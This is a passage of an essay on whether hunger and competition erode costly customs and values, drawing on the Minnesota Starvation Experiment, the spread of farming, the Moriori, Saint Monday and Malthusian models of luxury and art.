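An epidemic can remove a skill even when nobody has a reason to give it up. If 5% of adults can make a flute and a band of 200 adults shrinks to 20, an average of one flute-maker is left, and if the survivors are a random sample, the chance that there are none is about $0.95^{20}$, or 36%. The Inughuit relearned kayak-building from neighbours, but scattered Sirionó bands in hiding may have had nobody to ask. Without earlier records, it is hard to know which skills the Sirionó once had.

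### The Minnesota Starvation Experiment

In a famine, hunger comes with theft, disease and fear, so it is hard to tell what hunger does on its own. An experiment at the University of Minnesota in 1944–45 came closer to isolating the effects of hunger. *They starved so that others be better fed* (Kalm and Semba, 2005) recounts how the physiologist Ancel Keys and his colleagues recruited 36 conscientious objectors, men who had refused to fight in the Second World War, to learn how best to feed starved civilians.

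For the first 12 weeks the men ate well, averaging 3,492 kilocalories a day according to Time. For the next 24 weeks they ate about half as much, 1,600 to 1,800 kilocalories a day according to *One Page in the History of Starvation and Refeeding*, and lost about a quarter of their weight. The researchers then increased the men's food under controlled conditions before letting them eat freely.

The men were lively and responsive at the start, but hunger made them apathetic. Keys's report, quoted in *Not the Function of Eating, but Spontaneous Activity and Energy Expenditure*, says they also had spells of elation, which lasted from a few hours to several days and always ended in a low. *Might Starvation-Induced Adaptations in Muscle Mass, Muscle Morphology and Muscle Function* describes them as indecisive, careless about their appearance and reluctant to plan or join social activities. Their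 interest in sex also faded.

Other interests grew. Food came to dominate the men's thoughts, and some read cookbooks and collected recipes for meals they couldn't have. *Does Hunger Contribute to Socioeconomic Gradients in Behavior?* reports that they also smoked more and went on impulsive spending sprees. Hunger seems to have narrowed and redirected their interests, but not only toward things that helped them survive, since impulse buying doesn't help a hungry man.

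The rats in Alexander's fable give up art to spend the time scrounging. The volunteers' rations were fixed, so they got no extra food by seeing less of their friends, but they lost interest in company anyway, presumably because they were weak and preoccupied. Some of the ritual and sociability that disappears in real famines may disappear for the same reason. If so, its absence is weak evidence about whether people would do better without it.

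Most of this went away when the men ate properly again. Their scores for depression and other symptoms on a standard personality test returned to normal. The Minnesota Historical Society's *Starvation Experiment of Dr. Ancel Keys, 1944–1945* (2013) reports that 32 of the 36 men finished the experiment, and that their health and mood improved greatly.

The experiment was much milder than the worst famines. Prisoners in Nazi camps lived for years on as little as 400 to 800 kilocalories a day. The volunteers also believed in the purpose of the study, knew when it would end and had no hungry children to feed. Their recovery shows that a few months of severe hunger need not permanently change what an adult enjoys, but we can't infer from it what happens to a child who grows up in a famine.

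The men's apathy also doesn't show what ordinary poverty was like. Allen's bare-bones basket gave an adult man 1,940 kilocalories a day, only slightly more than their ration, yet people who lived at about that level worked and held weddings. These people had generally grown up short of food and had smaller bodies that needed less. The volunteers, by contrast, were well-fed Americans who suddenly had half as much to eat.

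### What people gave up first

During famine on Tikopia, people stopped serving food to guests before they cut the greetings. They shortened and scaled back the great rites before giving them up. The wider family lost its share of food before the household did. As far as these cases show a common order, people seem to have first given up the customs that took the most food and effort, whether or not those customs helped anyone survive.

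When food was short, people also stopped giving to more distant relatives, such as cousins, before closer ones, such as daughters. The same gift takes as much from the giver in either case, but people give the cousin less weight. In the earlier inequality $vb > c$, the cousin has a lower $v$, so help to the cousin stops first as $c$ rises.

Farming families also tried to put off losses they couldn't reverse. Thomas and colleagues summarise Michael Watts's research on Hausa farmers in northern Nigeria, who first turned to famine foods such as cassava and then borrowed grain from relatives. After that they took work elsewhere, sold small animals, borrowed from moneylenders and sold their furniture and tools. They pledged their land before they sold it, and left for good only at the end. In India, according to the same review, household members first supported one another more and cut back on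 financial commitments to outsiders, then later sold assets.

Many of the people involved did not see giving up mutual help as a sensible way to save resources. Peter Walker, who examined responses to famine in India, found that traditional societies attribute famine to the failure of kinship and village support. In their view, a shortage becomes a famine when people stop helping one another, which they would be unlikely to believe if they no longer valued that help.

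### Did the losses outlast the hunger?

The Minnesota volunteers recovered their interests, and the Ik share food today. In the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, the Maasai went through a period they call *Emutai*, "the wiping out", when droughts and epidemics among people and cattle led to starvation and war. Their osotua partnerships broke down because everyone needed help at once, but these also came back when conditions improved.

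Lasting losses did happen, but hunger alone rarely explains them. Famine may have weakened the Work of the Gods, a set of rites on Tikopia, but the chiefs kept performing the rites throughout. They ended when the last chiefs who still worshipped the old gods became Christians in the mid-1950s, after an epidemic. The Sirionó probably lost skills because the people who had them died.

Hausa farmers who sold their land faced a different kind of permanent loss. Richer neighbours bought it cheaply, so a family could survive the famine but be too poor afterwards to give as it once had, even if its values hadn't changed. This is closer to Bostrom's second kind of defeat, in which people keep their way of life but lose their share of the wealth. However, Watts's evidence doesn't show that the buyers were less generous or devout than the sellers before the famine.

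The record probably overstates how often people recovered. Anthropologists can revisit a community that still exists, such as the Ik, but if a community scattered during a famine, there is nobody to ask whether its festivals came back.

Being able to suspend a custom also makes it easier to keep in the long run. Suppose, with invented numbers, that holding a yearly feast causes 0.2 extra deaths per 1,000 people in an ordinary year and 10 in a famine year, and that famine comes once every 25 years. Families that always hold the feast lose about

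$$24 \times 0.2 + 10 = 14.8$$

extra people per 1,000 in each generation. Families that skip it in famine years lose 4.8. If the feast brings no benefits, selection would take about 12,000 years to reduce the first group from half the population to one in a thousand, but about 36,000 years to do the same to the second. A custom that people can drop for a year is therefore harder for competition to remove than one they insist on keeping.

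A custom suspended during a famine can resume only if somebody still remembers it when the food returns. The Ik who played Townsend's game were 34 years old on average, so most of them were born well after the famine of 1965–66. They must have learned to share from people who had lived through it, or from others whom those people had taught.

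## Which values and ways of life did competition remove?

A feast suspended during a famine is easier to restore than a way of life whose followers have lost their land to competitors. The clearest cases of value erosion would therefore be customs that disappeared because rivals without those customs took over, while people still had enough to eat.

### Did anyone choose farming?

Twelve thousand years ago nearly everyone foraged, and by AD 1500 most people farmed or herded. Assadi uses this change to illustrate how competition can lead to an outcome that almost no one would have chosen. Farming gets more food out of the same land, so farming communities grew larger. As they expanded, they fought foragers for territory and tended to win. The foragers moved away, died or took up farming. Even if most people had preferred foraging, they had no way to agree across continents to keep farming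 out. Assadi therefore disagrees with Jared Diamond, who called farming "the worst mistake in the history of the human race", on the grounds that nobody chose it.

Assadi's argument doesn't depend on the outcome being bad, and Assadi calls this reading of the history at least plausible. But a family that planted barley near a good hunting ground did choose to plant it, even if it didn't choose the crowded villages that followed. And pressure from farming neighbours can explain how farming spread but not how it began, because the first farmers had no such neighbours.

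According to Hanson's *The Age of Em*, farmers had less leisure, music and art than foragers. He also says they had more possessions, but their work was more tedious, their games were more competitive and their rituals were less emotionally intense. Because much of this would have felt wrong to a forager, he thinks farming societies relied on pressure to conform and on gods who punished bad behaviour. The Agta, who lose leisure when they farm, fit this account better than the average gardening society does. *Contemporary small-scale subsistence populations offer unique insights into human musculoskeletal health* adds that children in farming societies generally start work earlier.

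Hanson also thinks that people drifted back towards forager habits once they were rich enough, as elites did in farming societies and many people have done since industrialisation. If he is right, farming suppressed the old tastes without removing them. The oldest farming regions have had about 400 generations of farmers. If a heritable taste for play had carried a 1% reproductive disadvantage in each generation, people with the taste would have fallen from half the population to about one in 57. Since people everywhere still like to play, either the disadvantage was much smaller or farmers kept the taste but seldom acted on it.

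### Farmers' height and health

*Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture* cites a review that found people becoming shorter around the change to farming in 14 separate analyses from several continents. There were exceptions, some among people who took up wet-rice farming. Shorter height can be a sign of worse health. If farming did make people less healthy, foragers are less likely to have adopted it gladly, and competition is a more convincing explanation for its spread.

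Shorter skeletons don't prove worse health, because the farmers may have been migrants with genes for shorter bodies. To account for this, Marciniak, Bergey and colleagues (2022), in *An integrative skeletal and paleogenomic analysis of stature variation*, compared the heights of 167 prehistoric Europeans, based on bone measurements, with the heights predicted from the same people's DNA. Relative to these predictions, early farmers were 3.8 cm shorter than the foragers before them. Adjusting for ancestry as well reduced the gap to 2.8 cm, which could more easily be due to chance. By the Iron Age, people had made up most of the difference.

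Farming may also be blamed for a decline in body size that began earlier. *Dairying and the evolution and consequences of lactase persistence in humans* reports that people were already getting smaller in many regions before farming began there. *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* reports that height among foragers in the central Mediterranean was already falling slowly, and began to fall faster about 9,000 years ago, before farming reached the region.

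The Mediterranean study suggests that early farmers' bodies put less energy into growth and more into fighting disease and having children. That would explain how farming could spread even as farmers became less healthy. Competition between populations depends on how many children survive, and a woman who is 3 cm shorter but raises one more child adds more people to her community.

### Migration or imitation?

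Foraging could disappear because foragers took up farming or because farmers moved in and outnumbered them. Both count as selection, but only in the first case did foragers give up their old habits.

*Out-of-Anatolia* (2025) combines 30 ancient genomes with archaeological evidence and finds that local foragers in western Anatolia, in what is now Turkey, took up farming practices, while other people arrived from the east and mixed with them. Their descendants carried farming into south-eastern Europe.

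Further into Europe, foragers seem to have rarely converted to farming. In *Modeling the European Neolithic expansion suggests predominant within-group mating*, LaPolice, Williams and Huber (2025) simulated individual farmers and foragers who moved, had children, competed for food and died. They looked for the rates of learning and intermarriage that best matched the dates of early farming sites and the ancestry of 618 early European farmers. In the best-fitting simulations, fewer than one farmer in 1,000 converted a forager in any year, which gives a farmer at most about a 3% chance of converting anyone over 30 years of adult life. Penn State, the researchers' university, puts mating between the two groups at under 3% and says that conversion accounted for about 0.5% of the speed at which farming spread.

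Farming didn't need converts to spread. In the standard model of a growing population that wanders at random, the edge of the settled area advances at

$$v = \sigma\sqrt{2r},$$

where $r$ is the yearly growth rate and $\sigma$ is the typical distance a person moves in a year along one direction, such as east to west. LaPolice and colleagues found that a $\sigma$ of 5 km fitted best. If the farmers grew by 1.8% a year, like the settlers in Puleston's simulated valley, the edge would move 0.95 km a year. Radiocarbon dates suggest about 1 km. At that speed, farming moved about 25 km in a generation and took some 3,000 years to cross 3,000 km. Few foragers would have seen enough of this to know that their way of life was disappearing.

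The farmers may not have done much fighting either. Tsoupas, Reyna-Blanco and colleagues (2025), in *Local increases in admixture with hunter-gatherers followed the initial expansion*, ran similar simulations for the route from Anatolia to central Europe and compared them with genomes from 67 people. Farmers outnumbered foragers about five to one. But in the northern part of the route, the two groups competed about a fifth as strongly as they would have if they had needed all the same resources. They lived near each other for many generations, in some places for thousands of years, and mixed more as time went on.

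This weakens the part of Assadi's account in which farmers win land by fighting. The rest still holds up, because foragers eventually disappeared from the whole region. Two groups can live side by side peacefully while one grows from a small minority to nearly the whole population, which is Bostrom's second kind of defeat.

Foraging lasted longer where wild food was plentiful. Farmers settled in the south of what is now the Netherlands around 5500 BC, but most communities in the nearby Rhine–Meuse delta kept hunting, fishing and gathering long afterwards, according to Archaeology News. The delta had fish, waterfowl and large game close together, and its people exchanged tools and pottery styles with other groups without adopting those groups' way of life.

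### What farmers built instead

An obvious objection to calling this value erosion is that farmers made a great deal of art, and comparing Stonehenge with a forager camp hardly suggests that farming strips culture away. From about 4500 BC, farming communities from Spain to Scandinavia built stone tombs, avenues and circles. Farmers also had temples, priests, epic poems and festivals.

The objection refutes the strongest version of the argument, that competition removes everything that doesn't produce food or children. It is weaker against the claim that competition removes particular values and ways of life. The foragers of central Europe had their own songs, gods and languages, and these did not return when later farmers raised standing stones. The loss is small to someone who cares only that some art exists, but nearly total to someone who valued those songs or a life with few possessions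 and no lord.

Farming spread across Europe mainly through migrating farmers, but monument building probably spread by imitation, since distant groups of builders show few signs of close kinship. People are unlikely to have copied such laborious work if it had quickly ruined those who did it.

### The Moriori and the law of Nunuku

The Moriori are the first people of the Chatham Islands, which lie about 800 km east of New Zealand. According to their traditions, fighting between their ancestors ended when a spiritual leader called Nunuku forbade killing. Men could still fight with wooden staffs, but they had to stop as soon as anyone bled. The New Zealand Government's *Deed of Settlement of Historical Claims* (2020), which includes an account of events agreed by Moriori and the Crown, describes how each generation renewed the promise not to kill. A father took old weapons down from an altar,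 handed them to his son and explained that people had once killed with them, and the son then put them back.

Moriori largely kept this rule for about 500 years and shunned those who broke it. While everyone on the islands obeyed it, the rule put no one at a disadvantage. According to the agreed account, Moriori society developed as it did because resources were plentiful and there were no outside threats.

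Moriori first lost the seals that had given them most of their winter clothing and much of their food. European and American sealers arrived by the early 1800s and killed almost all the seals within a few decades.

In late 1835, about 900 people from two Māori tribes arrived on a British ship. Te Tari Whakatau, the New Zealand agency that handles Treaty of Waitangi settlements, says they had heard that the islands were attractive and believed Moriori would offer little resistance. Moriori welcomed and fed them. The newcomers began to take the land and killed a few people who resisted.

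Early in 1836, about 1,000 Moriori met to decide what to do. The young men wanted to fight, but the elders Torea and Tapata urged them to obey Nunuku's law. After three days of debate, they agreed to offer peace and share the islands. When the Moriori went home, the newcomers attacked. They killed about 300 people, a sixth of the population, enslaved the rest, and forbade them to marry or have children. By 1861 only 160 Moriori were left.

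When a New Zealand parliamentary committee examined the *Moriori Claims Settlement Bill*, Ngāti Mutunga o Wharekauri, a group representing Māori on the islands, raised concerns about the accuracy of this history. The committee concluded that the bill accurately summarised what Moriori and the Crown had agreed.

Poverty can't explain what happened to the Moriori, who reaffirmed Nunuku's law against killing after they had lost the seals and were poorer than their grandparents. The law became a disadvantage only when people arrived who didn't share it. It even helped to attract these people, who chose the islands partly because they expected little resistance. Unlike most of the customs discussed so far, the law didn't use up food or time that a family could have put into raising children, and by preventing feuds it probably saved lives for centuries.

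But Moriori might have lost the islands even if they had been willing to fight. They outnumbered the newcomers by about two to one, counting children, but the newcomers had guns and recent experience of war.

A court later made the loss of land permanent. By 1870 most of the Māori newcomers had returned to New Zealand, and Moriori outnumbered those who remained. But the judge who heard the land claims ruled that Moriori had lost their rights because Māori had conquered them, and he awarded Moriori about 3% of the land. Solomon (2019) objects that the judge disregarded their custom of peace and their decision not to fight.

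The Moriori kept their law despite competition. About 2,000 people are now registered with the Moriori trust, and they still honour the covenant. But the Moriori lost most of their population, their land and the everyday use of their language. If the newcomers had stayed and enforced the ban on marriage for another generation, the law would probably have disappeared with the last people who kept it.

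### Japan behind the sea

Japan's rulers also used isolation to preserve a way of life. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Dafoe describes how the Tokugawa shoguns, who governed from the early seventeenth century, kept samurai at the top of society and brought gunmaking under central control, until the country had lost the technology. Dafoe probably overstates the loss, since villagers went on using guns to scare animals away from their crops. But Japan did fall far behind Europe in weapons, and for about two centuries no one took advantage of that weakness.

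That changed in 1853, when the American naval officer Matthew Perry arrived with steamships and demanded that Japan open its ports. Within about 15 years the old regime had fallen, and the new government set out to learn everything it could from the West. Japan gave up the samurai order but remained independent, unlike the Moriori, who kept their law and lost their country. In both places the sea had protected a choice that nearby rivals would probably have ended much sooner.

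### Who abolished the holy days?

England's compulsory medieval holy days began to disappear for reasons that had little to do with competition. In 1536 the church under Henry VIII abolished most of those that fell in the harvest season or while the law courts were sitting. The official reasons were partly economic, including idleness and crops lost because nobody would gather them on a saint's day. But Protestant reformers also objected to the worship of saints. In 1552 Parliament fixed the number of holy days at 27, not counting Sundays, and allowed people to work even on those when they needed to.

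Many people wanted to keep the old holidays. In the autumn of 1536, parishioners at Watton in Yorkshire and Kirkby Stephen in Westmorland protested when their priests failed to announce a saint's day, and both places joined the northern rising against the king. In 1647, a Puritan Parliament abolished Christmas, Easter and Whitsun and gave servants and apprentices one Tuesday off a month instead. Christmas returned with the monarchy in 1660. Competition from rivals who worked through Christmas would have been harder to end than Parliament's ban.

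Competitive pressure was more visible in Catholic states. They had no doctrinal reason to drop saints' days, but in the eighteenth century Maria Theresa's government in Austria obtained the pope's permission to cut them. Austria had recently lost the rich province of Silesia to Prussia, and reformers in Catholic countries complained that Protestants gained an advantage by working more days.

A change in the law can also expose a custom to competition. A weaver who kept a saint's day lost nothing to his neighbours while the law forbade work, but once the law allowed it, he lost a day's pay to anyone less devout. The law of 1536 may have mattered less for the days it ended directly than for the customs it left unprotected, which people might otherwise have kept.

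### Saint Monday

"Saint Monday" was a joke name for the custom of taking Monday off. The custom had no official origin, so no church or government could abolish it. Many craftsmen worked for themselves or were paid by the piece. They received their pay on Saturday, drank and played on Sunday and Monday, and worked long hours later in the week to catch up.

Hans-Joachim Voth measured the decline of free Mondays and holidays in London using witness statements from the city's main criminal court. Witnesses often mentioned what they had been doing when they saw a crime, so Voth could use thousands of their statements to estimate when people worked, much as anthropologists use spot checks. Around 1760, Londoners were much less likely to work on Mondays than on other weekdays, and they still kept many religious and political holidays. By 1800 both patterns had almost disappeared. The working day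 was about as long as before, so nearly all of the 1,000-hour increase in annual working time came from extra days. If a working day lasted 11 hours, that is about 90 more days, of which Mondays could account for 52 at most.

In *The Industrious Revolution* (2008), the historian Jan de Vries argues that between about 1650 and 1850 households in north-western Europe chose to give up leisure and work more so they could buy goods such as tea, sugar, tobacco, cotton clothes, crockery and clocks. Lists of the belongings people left at death show more and more of these goods, even in periods when daily wages hardly rose.

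Allen and Weisdorf compared the number of days people worked with the number they needed to work to buy the basic basket. The comparison pointed to hardship among farm labourers, but it supports de Vries in towns, where people increasingly worked more days than they needed to. Voth's Londoners are harder to classify. Food prices and the number of children per worker were both rising in the late eighteenth century, so some of them may have worked on Mondays just to feed their families.

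Factory owners wanted a full week's work because they had to pay for an engine whether or not anyone came in, whereas a weaver's handloom could stand idle on a Monday at little expense. The custom of taking Mondays off, known as Saint Monday, lasted well into the nineteenth century in Birmingham, which had many small workshops. Douglas Reid's *The Decline of Saint Monday 1766–1876* (1976) links its end to steam power and to campaigns for a free Saturday afternoon, which many employers granted in return for regular work on Mondays.

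Each possible cause should leave different traces:

| Cause | What we would expect | Where it fits best |
|---|---|---|
| Law and doctrine | Sudden change, which a new government can reverse | Holy days in 1536 and Christmas in 1647 |
| Hardship | Longer work when food is expensive, with no new possessions | Farm labourers |
| Wish to buy goods | Longer work along with more possessions | Town households |
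| Competition between employers | Earliest change where machines are expensive | Saint Monday in Birmingham |

Only competition between employers is clearly a case of value erosion. A family that gives up its Mondays off to buy tea, because it prefers the tea, has exchanged one pleasure for another. If the family wants a tea set because the neighbours have one, the case is less clear, since families may then all work more without any of them gaining status.

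### Customs that ruined their keepers

The Shakers, a Christian sect in the United States, required all members to be celibate. They grew by winning converts and taking in orphans, and had several thousand members in the mid-nineteenth century. As converts became scarce, the sect shrank to a handful, though no rival attacked it and its members were not especially poor. This is as close as real history comes to the fable of the rats, because a custom disappeared through its effect on the number of children.

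The Shakers required celibacy, and we know about them because they lived in a literate country and left hymns, letters and furniture. A band of Ice Age foragers with the same rule would have left an ordinary-looking camp that people stopped using after a few decades. Because of this *survivorship bias*, we miss whole groups as well as lost songs and games, and the groups we can study had, on average, customs less likely to end the group than those of all the groups that existed.

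Suppose a fraction $p$ of societies have customs that help them last, and the rest have customs that endanger them. If a society of the first kind survives long enough for someone to describe it with probability $a$, and one of the second kind with probability $b$, then the share of helpful customs in the record is

$$\frac{pa}{pa + (1-p)b}.$$

Suppose, as an invented example, that half of all societies had customs that endangered them, and that 20% of those societies survived, compared with 80% of the others. Then 80% of the surviving societies would be ones whose customs had not endangered them. An anthropologist who studied every surviving society would conclude that culture and survival usually go together, even though this was true of only half of all societies.

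The Moriori were nearly lost from the historical record. Much of what we know about their traditions comes from Hirawanu Tapu, who was about 11 when the invasion came. He learned to write, and in 1862 he wrote out a petition listing the people who had died. If the invasion had come three centuries earlier, archaeologists would have found seal bones, stone tools and signs of a massacre, but no evidence that the victims had a law against killing.

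Survivorship bias is weaker when the evidence doesn't depend on a group's survival. London's court records cover the years before and after people gave up Saint Monday, and Mexican villages with badly timed festivals still exist, so they can be compared with their neighbours. Ancient DNA comes from foragers whose way of life disappeared as well as from the farmers who replaced them, but it doesn't preserve either group's songs.

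## Why did costly culture survive among the poor?

Although survivorship bias can explain why the historical record overstates how well culture fared, it can't explain why the poor societies that survived kept spending so much on feasts, ornaments and prayer. A household in any of these societies could have stopped, kept the food and raised more children, and after enough generations its descendants should have filled the village. The first step in explaining why this didn't happen is to estimate how much such a household would have gained.

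### A valley with songs in it

Take the valley from the earlier Malthusian example, which holds 100 people when all their work goes into food. Now suppose everyone spends a share $s$ of their working time on culture. Food per head is

$$f = \frac{(1-s)A}{N^a},$$

where $A$ stands for land and technique, $N$ is the number of people and $a$ measures how quickly crowding shrinks each person's harvest. The population grows or falls until $f$ equals the subsistence level $\bar f$, which gives

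$$N = \left(\frac{(1-s)A}{\bar f}\right)^{1/a}.$$

With $s = 0.2$ and $a = 0.5$, the population settles at $0.8^2 = 0.64$ of its culture-free level. The valley holds 64 people instead of 100, and each eats exactly as much as before.

Well-fed skeletons are therefore no evidence that a people's culture used no resources. Bones from the singing valley and a silent one next door would look the same. The difference would appear in population density, where the Mexican villages with badly timed festivals fell behind.

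Now let one household give up culture while the others carry on. It spends all its time on food and eats $1/0.8 = 1.25$ times as much as its neighbours. Suppose the extra 25% gives it 2.5% more descendants per generation, and children copy their parents exactly. The ratio of skippers to keepers then grows by a factor of 1.025 each generation, and skippers go from 1% of the valley to half of it in

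$$t = \frac{\ln 99}{\ln 1.025} \approx 186$$

generations, or about 4,700 years.

As the skippers multiply, the valley fills up and everyone's harvest shrinks. Births among the keepers used to match deaths, but now more of them die than are born. The first skippers gained an advantage, but their descendants lose it to crowding, and the valley ends up with 100 people who eat no better than the 64 singers did.

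The 2.5% is an invented figure, and much depends on it. The economist Lemin Wu (2015), in *If Not Malthusian, Then Why?*, uses a stronger response to food in his simulations, which he matched to English records of prices and population. On his figure, a household that ate 25% more would have about 12% more descendants per generation, and its habit would spread from 1% to half in roughly 1,000 years. Other assumptions slow it down or stop it:

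| Change to the example | What happens to the habit of skipping culture |
|---|---|
| None | Reaches half in 186 generations (4,700 years) |
| Food matters as much as Wu assumes | Reaches half in 41 generations (1,000 years) |
| Extra food matters in only one generation out of three | Reaches half in about 560 generations (14,000 years) |
| 1% of skippers' children take culture up again | Levels off at 59% of the valley |
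| 2% of skippers' children take it up again | Levels off at 18% |
| Keepers shun skippers, which costs a lone skipper 5% of descendants | Can't spread unless about 51% already skip |
| Culture itself brings 2.5% more descendants | Doesn't spread |

Costly culture can survive because children copy their parents imperfectly. If more than about one in 41 of the skippers' children return to the dances, skipping dies out even though it leaves people better fed. The table assumes that children switch in only this direction, which may overstate culture's chances of surviving. If 2.5% of children on each side switch in every generation, skippers settle at about 61% of the population and the dances persist among the rest.

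Punishment works differently, because its strength depends on how many people are left to punish. A family that skips the festival alone offends the whole village, but if half the village has stopped going, few neighbours mind. A custom protected by punishment can look secure for centuries and then collapse when something, such as the abolition of holy days or a wave of settlers, makes enough people abandon it at once.

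The usual penalty in a poor village is to refuse help, which saves the punisher food. This weakens a common objection to explanations based on punishment, which is that punishing takes effort, so villagers who leave it to others should do best.

Culture would also need only a small benefit to make up for the resources it used. If 90% of the children of people who skipped a custom found someone to marry, it would be enough for about 92% of the children of people who kept it to marry. No ethnographer could detect a difference that small by watching a village for a year, so a custom can look like a waste to a careful observer even when its benefits make up for the resources it uses.

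### Did selection remove luxuries?

Economists built models of this kind to explain living standards. Wu calls the two goods bread and flowers. Bread feeds people, while flowers only please them. More exactly, he ranks each good $j$ by its luxuriousness,

$$\frac{\partial U/\partial E_j}{\partial n/\partial E_j},$$

where $E_j$ is the amount a person consumes, $U$ is how well off that person is and $n$ is the growth rate of the population. Beef is a luxury next to potatoes but a necessity next to diamonds. Crops from overseas show the contrast. On estimates that Wu cites, tea, coffee and sugar had improved English lives by the late eighteenth century as much as a 16% rise in income would have, while potatoes produced about a quarter of the Old World's population growth between 1700 and 1900.

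Wu proves, in what he calls "free luxury" theorems, that when people in a stable Malthusian equilibrium come to want more luxury, those who remain after the population has adjusted are better off. The 64 singers, for example, eat as well as the 100 would have, and they also have songs. The loss falls on people who die early or are never born.

The same algebra leads to a puzzle. If people put a share $\beta$ of their resources into luxuries, living standards in the long run grow at the rate

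$$g_U = \beta\,(g_B - g_A),$$

where $g_B$ is how fast luxury techniques improve and $g_A$ is how fast subsistence techniques do. Wu gives several reasons to expect luxury techniques to improve faster. A weaver can keep a trade secret, but a farmer's neighbours can see what is growing in the field. Workshops can also divide labour more finely than farms, and nature puts fewer limits on what they make. So ordinary life should have become steadily more luxurious over thousands of years. Wu accepts Clark's view that it didn't, and concludes that something must have held luxuries back.

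His answer is selection between groups, mostly through migration. Suppose there are many identical villages, and one discovers a better way to grow flowers. Life there is more pleasant, so people move in from nearby villages until crowding makes it no better than anywhere else. By then its residents have more flowers but less bread than other villagers, and more of them die than are born. New migrants keep replacing them, bringing old habits and techniques that dilute the flower culture. Flower techniques mostly stay in the village because it has no surplus people to spread them, as villages with better bread techniques do.

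The flower village need not lose its flowers altogether. In the simplest version of the model, its lead over its neighbours in flower technique relative to bread technique, measured as a natural logarithm, settles at

$$\sqrt{\frac{g}{\delta\beta}},$$

where $g$ is how fast the lead would grow without migrants and $\delta$ is how strongly population growth responds to bread. If $g$ is 0.5% per decade, $\delta$ is 0.2 and $\beta$ is a half, the village stops pulling ahead when its lead reaches about 25%.

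Wu also simulated 100 regions on a square grid, with luxury techniques improving twice as fast as subsistence ones. Average living standards rose about tenfold in 10,000 years when no migrants carried techniques between regions. The upward trend vanished once migrants did so, even when only one person in a thousand would move in a given year to a neighbouring region twice as rich. In another version, where people copied newcomers only when the newcomers' methods were better, living standards rose slowly for about 20,000 years before levelling off.

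This route to value erosion is quite different from the one in the fable of the rats, where the artists starve next to harder-working neighbours. Here, people move to the artists' village because it is a good place to live, and their arrival erodes its culture.

The best evidence for such migration comes from European cities. In northern Europe between 1600 and 1650, urban deaths exceeded births by 0.33% of the urban population a year, but cities still grew by 0.32% a year because country people kept coming. Wu treats this as support for his theory, and it does show that people moved from places rich in food to places rich in other things. But the cities kept their theatres, guilds and craftsmen, so newcomers seem to have taken up city life more than they diluted it. Wu notes that assimilation would slow the dilution, and in these cities assimilation may have stopped it.

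Wu's other mechanism is war. In the fourth century BC the Chinese state of Qin, under the reformer Shang Yang, punished commerce, restricted entertainment and rewarded farming. Qin went on to conquer its six rivals and unite China in 221 BC. This is a clear case of a government cutting pleasures in order to compete. Wu adds that invaders from poorer regions brought down the western Roman Empire and Song China, both rich commercial societies for their time.

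Such a list leaves out the wars that luxury-loving states won. Rome spent centuries conquering poorer neighbours before any of them conquered Rome. Qin's dynasty fell about 15 years after it united China, though Wu argues that its suspicion of luxury influenced later dynasties. Wu doesn't count the victories on both sides over a long period, which would be necessary to show that selection ran in one direction.

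Dutta, Levine and colleagues (2018), in *Entertaining Malthus*, start from nearly the same model but see no need for selection. Wu co-wrote this paper too, so the disagreement is partly between two of his own papers. They call the second good circuses, which the abstract of an early draft defines as pure entertainment with "absolutely no impact on survival" (reprinted in Equitable Growth's *Morning Must-Read*, 2014). Food per person can stay at subsistence while everything else improves. They think this is roughly what happened, and that economic history looked flat largely because historians measured food.

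The two papers therefore disagree about the facts that need explaining:

| | Wu | Dutta and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Living standards before 1800 | No lasting rise | Varied much more than historians had thought |
| Why | Selection held luxuries back | Techniques for making luxuries changed |
| Does selection need to remove luxuries? | Yes | No |

Ian Morris's evidence from excavated houses supports Dutta and colleagues. If possessions other than food roughly tripled over several thousand years, selection at most slowed their growth. But people's lives may have improved too little for Clark to notice. On Wu's measure of well-being, tripling luxuries while keeping food constant makes people 73% better off if $\beta$ is a half, but only 25% if it is a fifth.

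Wu's theory also doesn't easily explain how much culture very poor people kept. In his two-village model, luxury shrinks towards nothing when selection is stronger than growth, and he suggests that this is why ancient people had almost none. His simulations keep some luxury only because he adds an assumption that luxury techniques improve much faster when luxuries are rare. The beads at Sungir and the festivals in Udaipur suggest that something stronger protected real people's culture.

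One possibility is that these "luxuries" weren't luxuries in Wu's sense, because they affected how many descendants people had.

### Art as courtship

In *The Beginnings of Art*, the ethnologist Ernst Grosse reasoned in the 1890s that if art were as useless as it looks, natural selection would long ago have "rejected the peoples which wasted their force" on it. Since art had flourished, he concluded that it must have some benefit. Miller (2001), an evolutionary psychologist, quotes this passage in *Aesthetic fitness* and argues that Grosse and his contemporaries had trouble finding the benefit because they looked for help with survival. Miller thinks art instead helped people attract mates.

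His model is the bowerbird. The male builds a bower, a display site used only to attract mates, and decorates it with berries, shells and flowers, which he replaces when they fade. A nine-inch golden bowerbird may build a bower nine feet high. Females inspect the bowers, mate with the best builders and raise their young alone elsewhere. The top males may mate with ten females in a day, while bad builders attract none.

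Female bowerbirds benefit from being choosy because a good bower is hard to fake. Building one must be hard for any male, but harder for a weak or sickly male than for a healthy one, so that only healthy males find a splendid bower worth building. Miller argues that human art similarly reveals the maker's health, skill and intelligence. He adds that making art requires a complicated brain, which bad genes or a bad childhood can damage in many ways.

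In the valley, this would mean that a household giving up dancing eats 25% more but finds its sons harder to marry off. If their poorer marriage prospects reduce the household's descendants by more than 2.4%, dancing survives.

When one man's courtship dancing wins him a wife, another man loses her, so all the dancing together produces no extra children. The valley still holds 64 people instead of 100. Wu compares luxury to the peacock's tail because selection among individuals keeps the display going while making the whole group smaller. A neighbouring group with plainer courtship could outnumber it. If Miller is right, competition between villages could therefore erode art even though competition within a village would not.

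The theory fits only some of the record. Poor people do dance and dress up where potential partners can see them, as the Arrernte did in the first weeks of the Engwura, but Arrernte men performed most of the Engwura's ceremonies apart from the women. Two of the most richly decorated people buried at Sungir were children, and Gittins and Pettitt found almost no sign of individual painters showing off at Lascaux. In many societies, women past childbearing age produce much of the pottery, baskets and textiles.

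Miller's answer to most of these cases is that he is explaining the capacity for art, not every use of it. Courtship could have shaped people's skill and taste long ago, and parents could later have used both to mourn a son. This is reasonable, but it makes the theory less useful for explaining how art survived among the poor. If the mourning brought no mates, families that spent less on it should still have done better.

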